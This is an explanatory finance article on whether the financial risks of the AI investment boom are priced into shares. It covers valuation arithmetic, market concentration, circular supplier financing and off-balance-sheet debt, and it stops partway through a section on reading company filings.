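# Are the Financial Risks of the AI Boom Already in Share Prices, and How Can Investors Tell?

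## What it means for a risk to be priced in

A risk is priced in when the share price already reflects its probability, its cost and the return investors demand for bearing it. Investors often use the phrase about the artificial intelligence boom, the surge in spending on chips, data centres and AI models that sped up from 2023. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, AI businesses now dominate the list of the world's most valuable companies, from the chip supplier Nvidia to hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centres) such as Amazon. Goldman Sachs expects global capital spending on AI to exceed $1 trillion in 2026.

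The market's worries about AI have changed. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the columnist Duncan Weldon recalls that investors long feared the technology would work too poorly to repay the money spent on it. Early in 2026 they feared instead that it worked so well it would ruin software companies. By September the discussion had shifted to overvaluation, dependence on a few companies, and suppliers funding their own customers. Weldon adds that railways and the internet both transformed the economy, but in both cases share prices rose far too high. So AI can succeed as a technology while shares in AI companies still prove a bad investment.

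In November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell 10% below its record. Investors holding those shares had received a discount for taking on the risks of the AI boom only if the price already reflected those risks when they bought.

### A share price as discounted cash

A share is a claim on the cash a company will pay its owners. Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash today, and uncertain cash is worth less than certain cash, so investors mark down future payments at a required return, the yearly return they demand for holding the asset. The result is the share's fundamental value:

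$$P = \frac{C_1}{1+r} + \frac{C_2}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{C_3}{(1+r)^3} + \cdots$$

Here *P* is the value today, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the cash investors expect in the first and second years, and *r* is the required return. Expected cash is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the cash grows at a steady rate *g* forever, the sum simplifies to *P* = *C*₁ / (*r* − *g*). A share that is expected to pay 6 next year, with growth of 3% and a required return of 8%, is worth 6 / 0.05, or 120.

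Cash flow is the hard part to estimate. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that an estimate for an AI infrastructure company has to allow for construction spending, ageing equipment, power, cooling and reliance on a few customers. An estimate for a company that sells AI models has to include the cost of running them and the loss of customers. Two analysts can therefore agree on next year's revenue but reach very different valuations.

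A risk can enter the price by lowering expected profits. Suppose the share will pay 6 next year if AI demand holds and 2 if it fails, with a 25% chance of failure. The expected payment drops from 6 to 5, and the share's value drops from 120 to 100.

A risk can also raise the required return. If investors still expect 6 but want 9% a year instead of 8%, the value is again 100. Investors have reason to ask for a higher return when a loss would coincide with losses on everything else they own, but not when they can dilute it by owning other shares. Wang and Chen note that AI losses may be hard to dilute because AI profits move with the investment cycle and with a few giant companies. An analyst who cuts the forecast for a possible AI slump and also adds a point to *r* for the same expected shortfall has counted it twice.

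The remaining route is a discount for a rare disaster. Imagine a 1% chance each year that the company collapses and its shares become worthless. Averaging that in takes the value from 120 to about 98.5. If the collapse would come in a general crash, when money is scarce and most needed, investors may treat the 1% as though it were 2%, and then the value is about 83. Strictly speaking this works through expected cash and the required return together. It deserves separate treatment because analysts' forecasts tend to describe the likeliest course of events and leave the disaster out, so the share looks mysteriously cheap for as long as nothing goes wrong. Wang and Chen give the general rule that covers all of these cases:

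$$P = E[M \times X]$$

*X* is what the asset pays, *M* is a weight that is larger in bad times than in good ones, and *E* is the average over all outcomes.

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, described the equity premium, the extra return investors require for the risk of holding shares, as low. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the premium was still near the bottom of its historical range in the November edition. This is some evidence against the view that investors are demanding a much higher return for AI risk. It isn't decisive, because the premium is an estimate and a low figure for the whole market could hide a higher one on AI shares.

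### Three ways the AI boom could cost shareholders money

An index or portfolio is concentrated when it depends on a few companies or on one common source of profit. Someone who buys an index fund to spread money across hundreds of businesses may still have much of it in companies that depend on AI spending, and if that spending drops, the biggest holdings fall together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in July that a small group of AI-related companies had driven part of the rise in share prices and made some global indices more concentrated.

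In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier. In the simplest case in Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy*, a chipmaker invests in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on chips. If the lab runs short of cash, the chipmaker loses the sales and the value of its investment at the same time. Before then, the sales may have made demand look stronger than it was.

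A company must meet its debts and long-term commitments whether or not the AI revenue arrives. Some of these commitments are off-balance-sheet, meaning they are binding future payments or guarantees that the company's accounts do not yet record as debt, such as a lease that has not begun. Because lenders are paid before shareholders, debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If a company's business is worth 200 and it owes 50, its shareholders' stake is worth 150. If the value of the business halves to 100, their stake falls to 50, a loss of two-thirds.

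Borrowing to pay for advanced computing in 2026 had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures that 樊 reports. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, put the commitments that seven companies do not record as debt at $3 trillion. That figure is an upper limit, with no discount for payments due years from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the total from the companies' filings and found that it consisted mostly of their own leases and orders, with guarantees for other companies making up about 4%.

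Finance professors disagree about how dangerous the AI boom is. In a panel that Chicago Booth Review published in October 2026, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that the economy has a lot at stake in AI, noting that hyperscalers dominate stock indices and have taken on more debt. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He sees AI as a big bet, like the internet in 1999, but thinks the worst dangers are those that strike many industries, such as war or a financial crisis. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought that when suppliers fund their customers, the feedback makes the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain, because Nvidia's lending to customers is small compared with its cash flows. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that such lending keeps the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

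Parker's point holds for the loans that chipmakers make themselves, but much of the money comes from elsewhere. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). An essay on interest.co.nz describes how trouble could spread from there. If doubts about borrowers cut off short-term funding, the borrowers would have to sell assets into a falling market, and the sales would push prices down further.

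### A share worth 150 or 50

Suppose a share is worth 150 if AI demand holds and 50 if it fails, and it trades at 120. Leave risk premiums aside for the moment, so that the price is simply the average of the two outcomes. Call the chance of failure *q*:

$$120 = 150 \times (1 - q) + 50 \times q$$

Solving gives *q* = (150 − 120) / (150 − 50), or 30%. With no risk of failure, the share would trade at 150. It trades 30 lower, at 120, because the risk is priced in.

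If the failure happens, the share still drops from 120 to 50, a fall of 58%. The discount makes the bet fair only on average. A buyer of ten such shares with unrelated outcomes can expect to gain 30 on each of seven and lose 70 on each of three, and so break even. Someone who owns just one, or ten that all depend on the same AI demand, doesn't get this averaging, so concentration matters even when every share is fairly priced.

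An investor who thinks failure is 40% likely values the share at 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 = 110, so she considers it overpriced at 120. She thinks the 30% probability of failure reflected in the price is too low, not that the risk has been left out. Another investor who puts the probability at 20% values the share at 130 and considers it underpriced.

The 30% may overstate the true chance of failure, because investors usually want some reward for bearing a risk like this one. If the true chance is 25%, the share is worth 125 on average, and a buyer at 120 can expect to gain 5 for taking the risk. Economists call the 30% a risk-neutral probability, which combines the true chance of an event with what investors pay to avoid it. The 30% also depends on guesses about the share's value in success and failure, since investors cannot work out both the likelihood and the size of a loss from one price.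 If failure would leave the share worth 20 instead of 50, the same price of 120 implies a 23% chance of failure. If the share would be worth 50 in failure but 180 in success, the implied chance is 46%.

### Four claims that people run together

"It's priced in" can mean that investors know about the risk, that the share price reflects it, that the price is right, or that the price will not fall. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

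Investors clearly know about the AI risks. When the Federal Reserve asked its contacts about threats to the financial system for its November report, they mentioned AI more than anything else, according to 樊, and many named high share prices and complex AI financing. But knowing that a risk exists doesn't tell investors how large it is. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* contrasts private lending to software companies, which many lenders disclose loan by loan, with the financing of AI infrastructure, which is much harder to observe. Investors can't accurately price loans they can't see, though they can value shares lower to account for the uncertainty.

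A risk is priced in only if the share would cost more without it. In the example, a price of 145 would imply only a 5% chance of failure, so the risk would be barely priced in despite being widely known. The Federal Reserve judged in November that enthusiasm for AI had lifted share valuations, while concern about companies' spending and borrowing plans had held them back. This suggests that actual share prices include some discount for the risk, but the Fed gave no figure for its size, which would have to be measured.

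Saying that the price is right goes further, because it means the market's estimates of the odds and costs are correct. Most talk of a bubble, a period in which prices stand well above fundamental value, denies this claim. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in November that Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, put the chance that an AI bubble already exists at 70%. His figure isn't comparable to the 30% in the example, because his is the chance that prices are too high and the 30% is the chance that AI demand fails. The 30% could be accurate even in a market with no bubble.

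A share can still fall when its price already reflects the risk, just as a house priced for flood risk can still flood. The price can also fall before any failure occurs. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of failure from 30% to 40%, the share drops from 120 to 110, even while AI demand is holding up. Nor does a fall prove that the share was overpriced. A share that falls to 50 may have been fairly priced at 120, because outcomes with a 30% chance happen quite often. For the same reason, the 10% drop in the S&P 500 does not by itself show whether prices had been too high.

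### Whether to trust the market's odds

The efficient-market view, which Wang and Chen trace to the economists Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama, holds that prices reflect the available information because investors compete to profit from it. If public figures showed AI demand weakening, the fastest investors would sell until the price reflected the news, and only another surprise could move it again. On this view, the circular deals and the borrowing are in the price as soon as the public can read about them, and the investor with her 40% ought to ask what she knows that the buyers at 120 don't. Fama warns that anyone trying to prove the market wrong faces the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to calculate the right price.

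Several arguments suggest that share prices don't contain all available information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that if they did, nobody would have a reason to pay to gather it. Robert Shiller argued a year later that share prices swing more than later dividends seem to justify. Investors who spot a mistake in the price may also be unable to correct it, as Wang and Chen explain in their survey of this research. A sceptic can sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, but she loses money while the price rises and may run out before she is proved right. Some professionals who suspect a bubble prefer to profit from it while prices are rising. If everyone who puts the chance of failure at 40% stays out of the market for reasons like these, the people who put it at 30% do the buying, and the share stays at 120 however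 many doubters there are.

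## Measuring how much of the market depends on AI

An S&P 500 index fund holds each company in proportion to its market value, so the quickest way to measure concentration is to add up the weights of the biggest holdings. The ten largest companies made up 17% of the index in 2015 and almost 40% in September 2026, according to *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026). Part of that rise came during 2026, when their share went from 36.5% at the end of March, according to *Exploring Investors' Concerns About Equity Market Concentration* (Alford, Azoulay and Schmidt, 2026), to about 38% at the end of June, according to Chase.

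A top-ten weight ignores everything below tenth place, and it can't distinguish ten equal giants from one colossus and nine smaller companies. The effective number of stocks uses every weight *w* in the index:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots + w_n^2}$$

The effective number is 500 for an index of 500 equal holdings and 1 for an index with all its value in one company. If ten stocks each make up 4% of an index and another 490 share the remaining 60% equally, the ten contribute 10 × 0.04² = 0.016 to the sum of squared weights, and the 490 contribute about 0.0007. One divided by 0.0167 is about 60, so by this measure the index is as spread out as 60 equal stocks. *The Fallacy of Concentration* (Kritzman and Turkington, 2025) applied the formula to the S&P 500. The later journal version gives an effective number of about 45, according to PWL Capital's *The US Stock Market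 is Concentrated. So What?* (2026).

The formula does not account for whether the companies rise and fall together. Suppose each of the ten has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 30% from events unrelated to the wider market. If those events are also unrelated to one another, their effects mostly cancel out, and together they give the index a volatility of about 3.8%. If the correlation between them is 0.5, that rises to 8.9%, and if it is 1, to 12%. In that last case the ten count as a single holding, and the effective number drops from 60 to 6.

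The big AI companies have good reason to move together, because they buy from one another. A chipmaker's revenue is a cloud company's spending, and long-term purchase commitments tie them closer. If the cloud company cuts its orders because its own customers won't pay for AI, both lose. (If it merely finds a cheaper way to do the same work, it keeps the money the chipmaker loses, and an index fund that owns both is partly protected.)

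*Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks* (2026) covers the 20 largest S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2025 and finds that squared weights alone understate concentration risk by more than half compared with a measure that includes correlations. Kritzman and Turkington also tried measures that include correlations and volatilities, and found the same trends as with weights alone. Squared weights therefore seem good enough for tracking whether concentration is rising, but poor for measuring how much risk comes with it.

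### Which companies count as AI stocks

Estimates of AI's share of the index depend heavily on which companies are counted. Sector labels are easy to look up but a bad guide. Morningstar's *After the Latest AI Stock Rally, Investors Face a Reality Check* points out that the technology sector excludes Alphabet and Meta, which count as communication services, and Amazon, which counts as a consumer company. Allspring's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026) uses the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), which includes a carmaker but no maker of memory chips.

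Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, adds Broadcom, AMD and Micron to those seven and calls the result the "AI Big 10", according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) uses a broader classification by J.P. Morgan's Michael Cembalest, which includes 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

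| Companies counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven | March 2026 | about 32% of the S&P 500 | Allspring |
| Technology sector | 31 May 2026 | 37.5% of the US market | Morningstar |
| "AI Big 10" | October 2026 | 42% of the S&P 500 | Wallstreetcn |
| 41 AI-related companies | October 2026 | 48.7% of the S&P 500 | Bianco |

Goldman Sachs put AI stocks at nearly 45% of the S&P 500's weight in April, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). Axios' *What the stock market needs from the AI trade in 2026* gave a figure of nearly 50% in January, counting all companies "tied to the technology".

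If AI shares fell 40% and all other shares were unchanged, the index would lose about 17% using Hartnett's list of AI shares and 19% using Bianco's. The gap between the two losses would probably be smaller in practice, since a utility with some data-centre customers is unlikely to fall as far as a chipmaker.

The choice of list matters more for historical comparisons. Hartnett compares his 42% with 40% for the Nifty Fifty (the favourite large US companies of the 1960s and early 1970s), 41% for the dot-com bubble, 44% for Japan and 63% for US railways in 1881. Bianco compares the 49% from his broader list with the same figures and finds that only the railways exceed it. But he widened only the modern list. A railway list drawn as broadly might include the steelmakers that supplied the track.

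A yes-or-no list also treats a company that depends on AI the same as one that only benefits from it. An analyst can get a better measure by multiplying each company's index weight by the share of its profit that depends on AI spending, then adding up the results. In an invented example, a chipmaker that makes up 8% of the index and earns 90% of its profit from AI contributes 7.2 percentage points of exposure, while a utility that makes up 0.5% of the index and earns 20% of its profit from data centres contributes 0.1. The profit shares are usually guesses, so it makes sense to do the calculation with both high and low estimates.

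### Shares of profit and of profit growth

According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Wallstreetcn, the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the index's market value and 37% of its expected profit in October 2026. These shares imply that investors paid only about 14% more per dollar of expected profit for the ten than for the rest. Alford and colleagues found a much larger premium in March. They averaged three ratios (price to earnings, to book value and to sales) and found the top ten at 2.05 times the level of other stocks, against a historical mean of 1.48. Some of the difference is probably because companies with high profit margins look expensive relative to their sales even when they don't relative to their earnings.

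Profit growth is concentrated in far fewer companies than profit itself. Goldman expected the index's earnings per share to grow 27% in the third quarter of 2026, with Micron contributing 19% of that growth and Nvidia 15%. The ten biggest contributors accounted for 68% of the expected growth, up from 48% the quarter before. By theme, AI infrastructure companies accounted for 54% and hyperscalers for another 19%. Goldman expected the median company's earnings to grow just 9%.

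But shares of growth are easy to misread. The ten biggest contributors to growth differ from the ten biggest companies, and this quarter they included Boeing and several oil companies. A company can also make the list because it had a terrible quarter a year earlier. According to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026), Boeing, Meta and the satellite company EchoStar had all taken large charges in the same quarter of 2025.

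Some reassuring figures can understate how much the market depends on AI. The data firm FactSet forecast 27.7% earnings growth for the 493 S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven, but that group includes the chipmaker Micron. FactSet's forecast for the whole index was 29.0%, or 20.0% without Micron and Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). Without the ten biggest contributors, the forecast was 10%, according to 정 (2026), in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*, which is still respectable but about a third of the rate for the whole index.

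### AI exposure in the rest of a portfolio

Investors who own more than the largest technology companies may still depend on AI spending. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* describes a basket of 48 large stocks that benefit from AI investment, spread across semiconductors, capital equipment, metals, utilities and hardware. The basket accounted for 42% of the market's return over 12 months. Five hyperscalers do most of the buying, with combined capital spending of roughly $760 billion in 2026. If they cut back, companies in several sectors would lose orders at once, so a portfolio spread across those sectors is less diversified than it looks. Some companies in the basket are less exposed. Makers of grid equipment, for example, also sell to utilities that are replacing old lines and to factories that are switching to electricity.

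Bonds have also become a less reliable way to avoid AI risk. Hyperscalers made up about 4.8% of a leading index of US investment-grade corporate bonds in mid-2026, up 78% in a year, according to Morningstar's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk*. That share is still small, but an investor who holds an S&P 500 fund and a corporate bond fund now has AI companies in both.

Investing outside the US reduces exposure to AI only in some markets. Ten companies made up 41% of the MSCI Emerging Markets Index in mid-2026, and three chipmakers, SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC, made up 29%. By contrast, Alford and colleagues found that the top ten companies in developed markets outside the US made up 12% of the index.

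### What theory says a giant company should return

In the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of required returns, a share's required return is the safe interest rate plus its beta times the equity premium. Beta measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Setbacks specific to one company, such as a failed product, normally don't affect its beta because they average out in a broad portfolio. But when the company is a big part of the market, its setbacks also move the market, so they do affect its beta.

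To see by how much, split the company's return into a part that common forces drive and a part *e* that is entirely its own. A company with weight *w* contributes *w* × *e* to the market's return. The covariance between the company and the market therefore includes *w* times the variance of *e*. Beta is that covariance divided by the market's variance, so the company's own risk adds

$$\Delta\beta = \frac{w\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_m^2}$$

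where σₑ is the company's own volatility and σₘ is the market's. With a weight of 8%, own volatility of 30% and market volatility of 16%, the addition is 0.08 × 0.09 / 0.0256, or about 0.28. At an equity premium of 5%, that raises the required return by 1.4 percentage points. A company with 0.1% of the index and the same volatility would need less than 0.02 points.

The extra 1.4 points raise the required return from 8% to 9.4%, which lowers the share's value from 120 to about 94. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the company keeps its 8% weight forever.

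The effect is larger when several big companies share the same source of risk. In the earlier example of ten stocks at 4% each, each one's beta rises by 0.14 if the companies' own shocks are unrelated. If the shocks have a correlation of 0.5, each company also moves with the other nine, and its beta rises by 0.77. On this theory, investors should worry much more about a shared dependence on AI spending than about the size of any single company.

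Adding the full 0.28 to a beta estimated from past returns would count some of the company's own risk twice, because that beta already includes the risk at whatever weight the company had at the time. Betas across the whole market must also average 1, weighted by size, so a higher beta for the giants means a lower average beta for other companies. *A note on the CAPM with endogenously consistent market returns* (2021) makes the related point that once single companies have significant weights, each share's expected return depends on the risks of all the others.

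*A two-Factor Asset Pricing Model and the Fat Tail Distribution* raises the possibility of a "concentration premium", on the grounds that a market with a few giant firms is never fully diversified. Adding more companies hardly helps. Under Zipf's law, the second-largest company is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. If firm sizes follow this pattern, a market of 500 companies has an effective number of about 28, and a market of 5,000 has an effective number of only about 50.

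Others think the premium is too small to matter. Haghani and White (2026), in *Concentrating on Concentration*, cite their 2021 estimate that the largest stock needed only 0.08 points more expected return than the hundredth-largest to justify its weight. The beta formula gives a result that small only with much lower inputs, such as a weight of 2% and own volatility of 15%. Concentration has increased since 2021, and *Granular Stock Market*, by Alfarano and Blanco-Arroyo, finds that a few large firms' own variances increasingly drive the part of market volatility that comes from individual companies. A premium of 0.08 points looks too low for an AI company in 2026, although the 1.4 points in the example may be too high for most very large companies.

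Investors may not actually demand this return. Abolghasemi (2022) found that exposure to "granularity", the market's dependence on a few large firms, earns a premium across stocks and bonds. But Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2025), in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, describe a mechanism that works the other way. Money flowing into index funds raises the prices of the largest firms the most and makes their shares more volatile. The added risk discourages sceptics from betting against them. In that case, these firms' own risk keeps their prices too high, whereas the capital asset pricing model implies it should lower them. Haghani and White reply that markets were just as concentrated decades before index funds existed, which is a fair objection to treating index funds as the sole cause.

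### Whether concentrated markets go on to return less

In October 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that the S&P 500 would return about 3% a year over the next decade, within a range from −1% to 7% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *The S&P 500's decade of eye-popping returns is over*). David Kostin, then the bank's chief US equity strategist, explained the forecast in an interview in *Market Concentration* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). His model used valuation, profitability, interest rates, the state of the economy and market concentration, which he measured over about a century as the size of the largest stock relative to the stock at the 75th percentile. Without concentration, the model forecast 7% a year, so including it lowered the forecast by four percentage points.

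So far, returns have been well above the forecast. The index returned 18% in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs (2026), and 정 reports that it was up about 11% for 2026 by late October. Compounded, that is 31% in less than two years. The forecast of 3% a year amounts to 34% over the whole decade, so from that point the index would have had to return about 0.3% a year for eight years to match it. The November drop raised that required return slightly.

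Two good years don't refute Kostin's ten-year forecast, and he found no link between concentration and returns over the following week, month, six months or year. He also warned that his model had been too pessimistic in earlier periods of rapid technological change. The bigger weakness is that the four points rest on a handful of episodes, because a century contains only ten separate decades and few of them began with a highly concentrated market.

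Kritzman and Turkington reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from 1926 to 2025 to test a rule that moves money from shares into cash as the market becomes more concentrated. The rule earned 4.7% a year above cash with a volatility of 12.1%. A portfolio that always held the rule's average allocation to shares, 67.8%, earned 5.6% with a volatility of 10.7%. Later tests favoured the steady portfolio less clearly. PWL Capital reports that it earned more in four of the six countries in the journal version. Haghani and White tested similar rules using other measures of concentration and found almost no difference in return per unit of risk (0.416 for the rules, 0.430 for a steady mix). Cutting back on shares because the market is concentrated has therefore not improved results, though it may not have hurt them much.

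These results conflict with Kostin's less than they seem to. The trading rule adjusts every month, and Kostin also found no effect over short periods. Kritzman and Turkington's other main test compared ten sectors over 26 years and found that a sector's concentration explained almost none of its return or risk in the following year. But that test removes whatever affected all sectors in a given year, so it can't show whether the market as a whole does badly when it is concentrated.

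Kritzman and Turkington conclude that concentration doesn't affect risk. Their strongest evidence comes from dividing the S&P 500 into five groups of equal total value. The group with the largest companies holds eight on average and the group with the smallest holds 328, yet their volatilities are nearly the same, at 22.6% and 21.9%. However, the three groups in between all have volatilities of just under 20%, so a shift in value from medium-sized companies to the largest does seem to add some risk. Alford and colleagues found that including the top ten companies raised the S&P 500's volatility by only about 1% of its level on average over three decades, and lowered it in the past few years. They worry more about a sudden large fall, which ordinary volatility wouldn't reveal in advance. Jisok Kang, whose research Cambridge Judge Business School summarises, found that concentration does raise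 market volatility, partly by making other stocks move together.

Carlson cites a finding by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley that S&P 500 returns were above average while concentration was rising and below average while it was falling. Investors can't use this popular statistic to predict what comes next, because the link is mostly arithmetic. When the biggest companies do well, they lift both the index and their own share of it.

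### Whether the giants earn their weight

Owen Lamont put the chance of an AI bubble at 70% in November 2026, but two years earlier he told Nathan and Grimberg that worries about concentration were "totally overblown". The two views are compatible because he thinks that expensive shares do badly whether or not they dominate the index. He also thinks that weights had risen mainly because profits had become more concentrated in the largest firms. Two past episodes support his view that high prices, rather than concentration, are the problem. AT&T was 12.7% of the US market in June 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, yet Haghani and White note that people who bought then earned extraordinary returns. In June 1973 the market was concentrated and its most popular shares were expensive, and the ten largest companies went on to trail the S&P 500 over every period that MFS (2024) examined.

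Kostin answers that valuation and concentration must be separate influences, because valuation explains less than 10% of the variation in concentration. But the two could be unrelated in most years and still coincide in the few that came before decades of poor returns.

The evidence on profits mostly favours Lamont. Haghani and White cite work by Bye, Kvaerner and Werker showing that revenue, profit and cash flow have become concentrated in step with market value. In October 2026, the ten largest companies accounted for 37% of expected profit, which comes close to justifying their 40% share of the index. Companies can also become giants by luck. In the same researchers' model, identical companies' values fluctuate at random by 27.5% a year, and after 50 years about 1% of the companies hold a third of the market's value.

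It does so only if the profits last. Kostin calculated that about 3% of S&P 500 companies in the past four decades had kept revenue growing by at least 20% a year for ten years, which was roughly what investors expected of the Magnificent Seven in 2024. The profits also come from a narrower range of businesses than in earlier concentrated markets. The ten largest companies made up 39% of the index in 1964, but they included AT&T, General Motors, Exxon and IBM, and a bad year for cars did little harm to the telephone business. In 2026 a bad year for data centres would reduce profits at Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom at the same time and undermine much of the case for their weights in the index.

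## Tracing circular financing and debt through company accounts

Some of the profit behind those index weights comes from sales that the seller helped to pay for. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 circular deals struck since 2023. The deals combined about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or 68 cents of funding for each dollar of promised sales. In April 2026 the IMF expected trouble at companies relying on such deals to have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu were warning on the IMF's blog that stress at a funded company could weaken the debt tied to the deals, hurting lenders as well as suppliers.

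OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a party to several of the largest AI deals. In 2025 it agreed to pay Oracle more than $300 billion for data-centre capacity and to buy $90 billion of chips from AMD, according to Badar in *The potential and the froth within the bubble*. AMD gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) with which it could acquire 10% of AMD. OpenAI didn't have the revenue to pay for the Oracle contract and relied on investors' money. The contract looks like an ordinary sale, but it becomes circular if those investors include the chipmakers that supply Oracle.

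### How an investment of 10 can add 175 to market value

Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a customer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chips cost 3 to make, so the gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) is 70%, and pre-tax profit rises by 7. The 10 doesn't count as an expense, because the chipmaker has exchanged cash for shares. If investors value the company at 25 times its pre-tax profit, the deal adds 175 to its market value.

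The 70% margin in the example is realistic, since Nvidia forecast a gross margin of about 74% for the quarter ending in October 2026. Nvidia also forecast a tax rate of about 17% for the year. Investors normally apply a multiple to profit after tax. At that tax rate, the example's profit would be 5.8 after tax, which would support a value of 145 instead of 175.

The chipmaker has 3 less in cash because it paid the customer 10, received the 10 back as revenue and spent 3 on production. If it paid a fair price for its stake, the stake is worth 10 and the deal has made shareholders 7 better off. The other 168 of market value depends on the customer buying as much every year from then on, though the investment covers only one year's chips.

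An analyst can correct for this by valuing the self-funded sales separately. If the chipmaker's total pre-tax profit is 100, including the 7, a multiple of 25 gives a value of 2,500. Applying the multiple only to the other 93 gives 2,325, and adding the one-off gain of 7 gives 2,332, about 7% less. If the customer then fails and the stake becomes worthless, the value is 2,322. Almost all of the overvaluation therefore comes from applying a multiple to sales that may not recur, and very little from the stake. (Gains on the stake can also enter reported profit, and they need taking out before the multiple goes on.)

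The correction is too large if the customer later pays for its purchases with its own money. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance of that can add back about half of the 175.

Nvidia's stakes in its customers give a rough idea of how much of its revenue it could be funding itself. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put those stakes at $101 billion in mid-2026, when Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion a quarter, or about $385 billion a year. If customers had spent all $101 billion on Nvidia's chips in one year, it would have paid for 26% of sales. The true share is probably much lower, because such stakes build up over several years and part of their value may be price gains. But equity also helps customers borrow. In the IMF's 14 deals, each dollar of equity came with more than two dollars of debt, so supplier money may support more sales than it directly pays for.

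### Whether suppliers are funding real demand

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Many of the borrowers went bankrupt after 2000, and the equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and the customers.

The AI suppliers are in a stronger position. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), a November 2026 speech by a Federal Reserve governor, puts the equity that large cloud companies and chipmakers hold in AI labs and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion. *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (Rowan, 2026) reports that Barr described this as a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the recipients. This suggests that suppliers could absorb the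 loss of the stakes, but it is little help in judging the effect of lost sales, which were many times larger in the worked example.

In its defence, Nvidia says that demand is real and that its investments serve a commercial purpose. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in the company's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, "are sold out". Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported his argument that the investments help ensure all the top AI models run on Nvidia's chips.

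The defence is better than it first appears if chips really are sold out. If Nvidia hadn't funded one customer, another would have bought the same chips with its own money, and Nvidia would still have earned the 7 of profit. In that case its investment changes who gets the chips but has little effect on total sales, so the analyst should make no correction. But this is true only if the customers waiting in line don't need funding too.

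By mid-2026 that was less clear. Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew 13% in the quarter to July, while revenue from all other customers grew 25%. Those other customers include start-ups that depend on outside finance, but also governments and ordinary companies, so the faster growth could equally mean that AI use is spreading.

A more direct test is to compare what a funded customer earns from outsiders with what it spends. Barr likewise said that these businesses eventually need paying customers to replace money from their suppliers. A cloud start-up might spend 100 a year, with 60 coming from its own customers and 40 from suppliers. If it spends 150 a year later and earns 110 from customers, suppliers fund 27% of its spending, down from 40%. If it earns only 75, they fund 50%, even though its revenue grew by a quarter.

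### Where to look in a company's filings

US-listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and most of these exposures appear in the notes. The related-party note covers dealings with companies that the filer controls or strongly influences, which usually means a stake of at least 20%. A supplier that owns 5% of an AI lab can leave the lab out of this note, so analysts also need the investments note and individual deal announcements. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once (reported in Quartz, 2026).

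Companies must also disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, although they needn't name it. Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025) shows that four direct customers accounted for a significant part of what Nvidia was owed in October 2025. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers for someone else, so the analyst has to work out who the final buyer is and where its money comes from.

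A supplier can also fund customers by letting them pay later. Days sales outstanding measures how long they take:

$$\text{DSO} = \frac{\text{unpaid customer bills}}{\text{quarterly revenue}} \times \text{days in the quarter}$$

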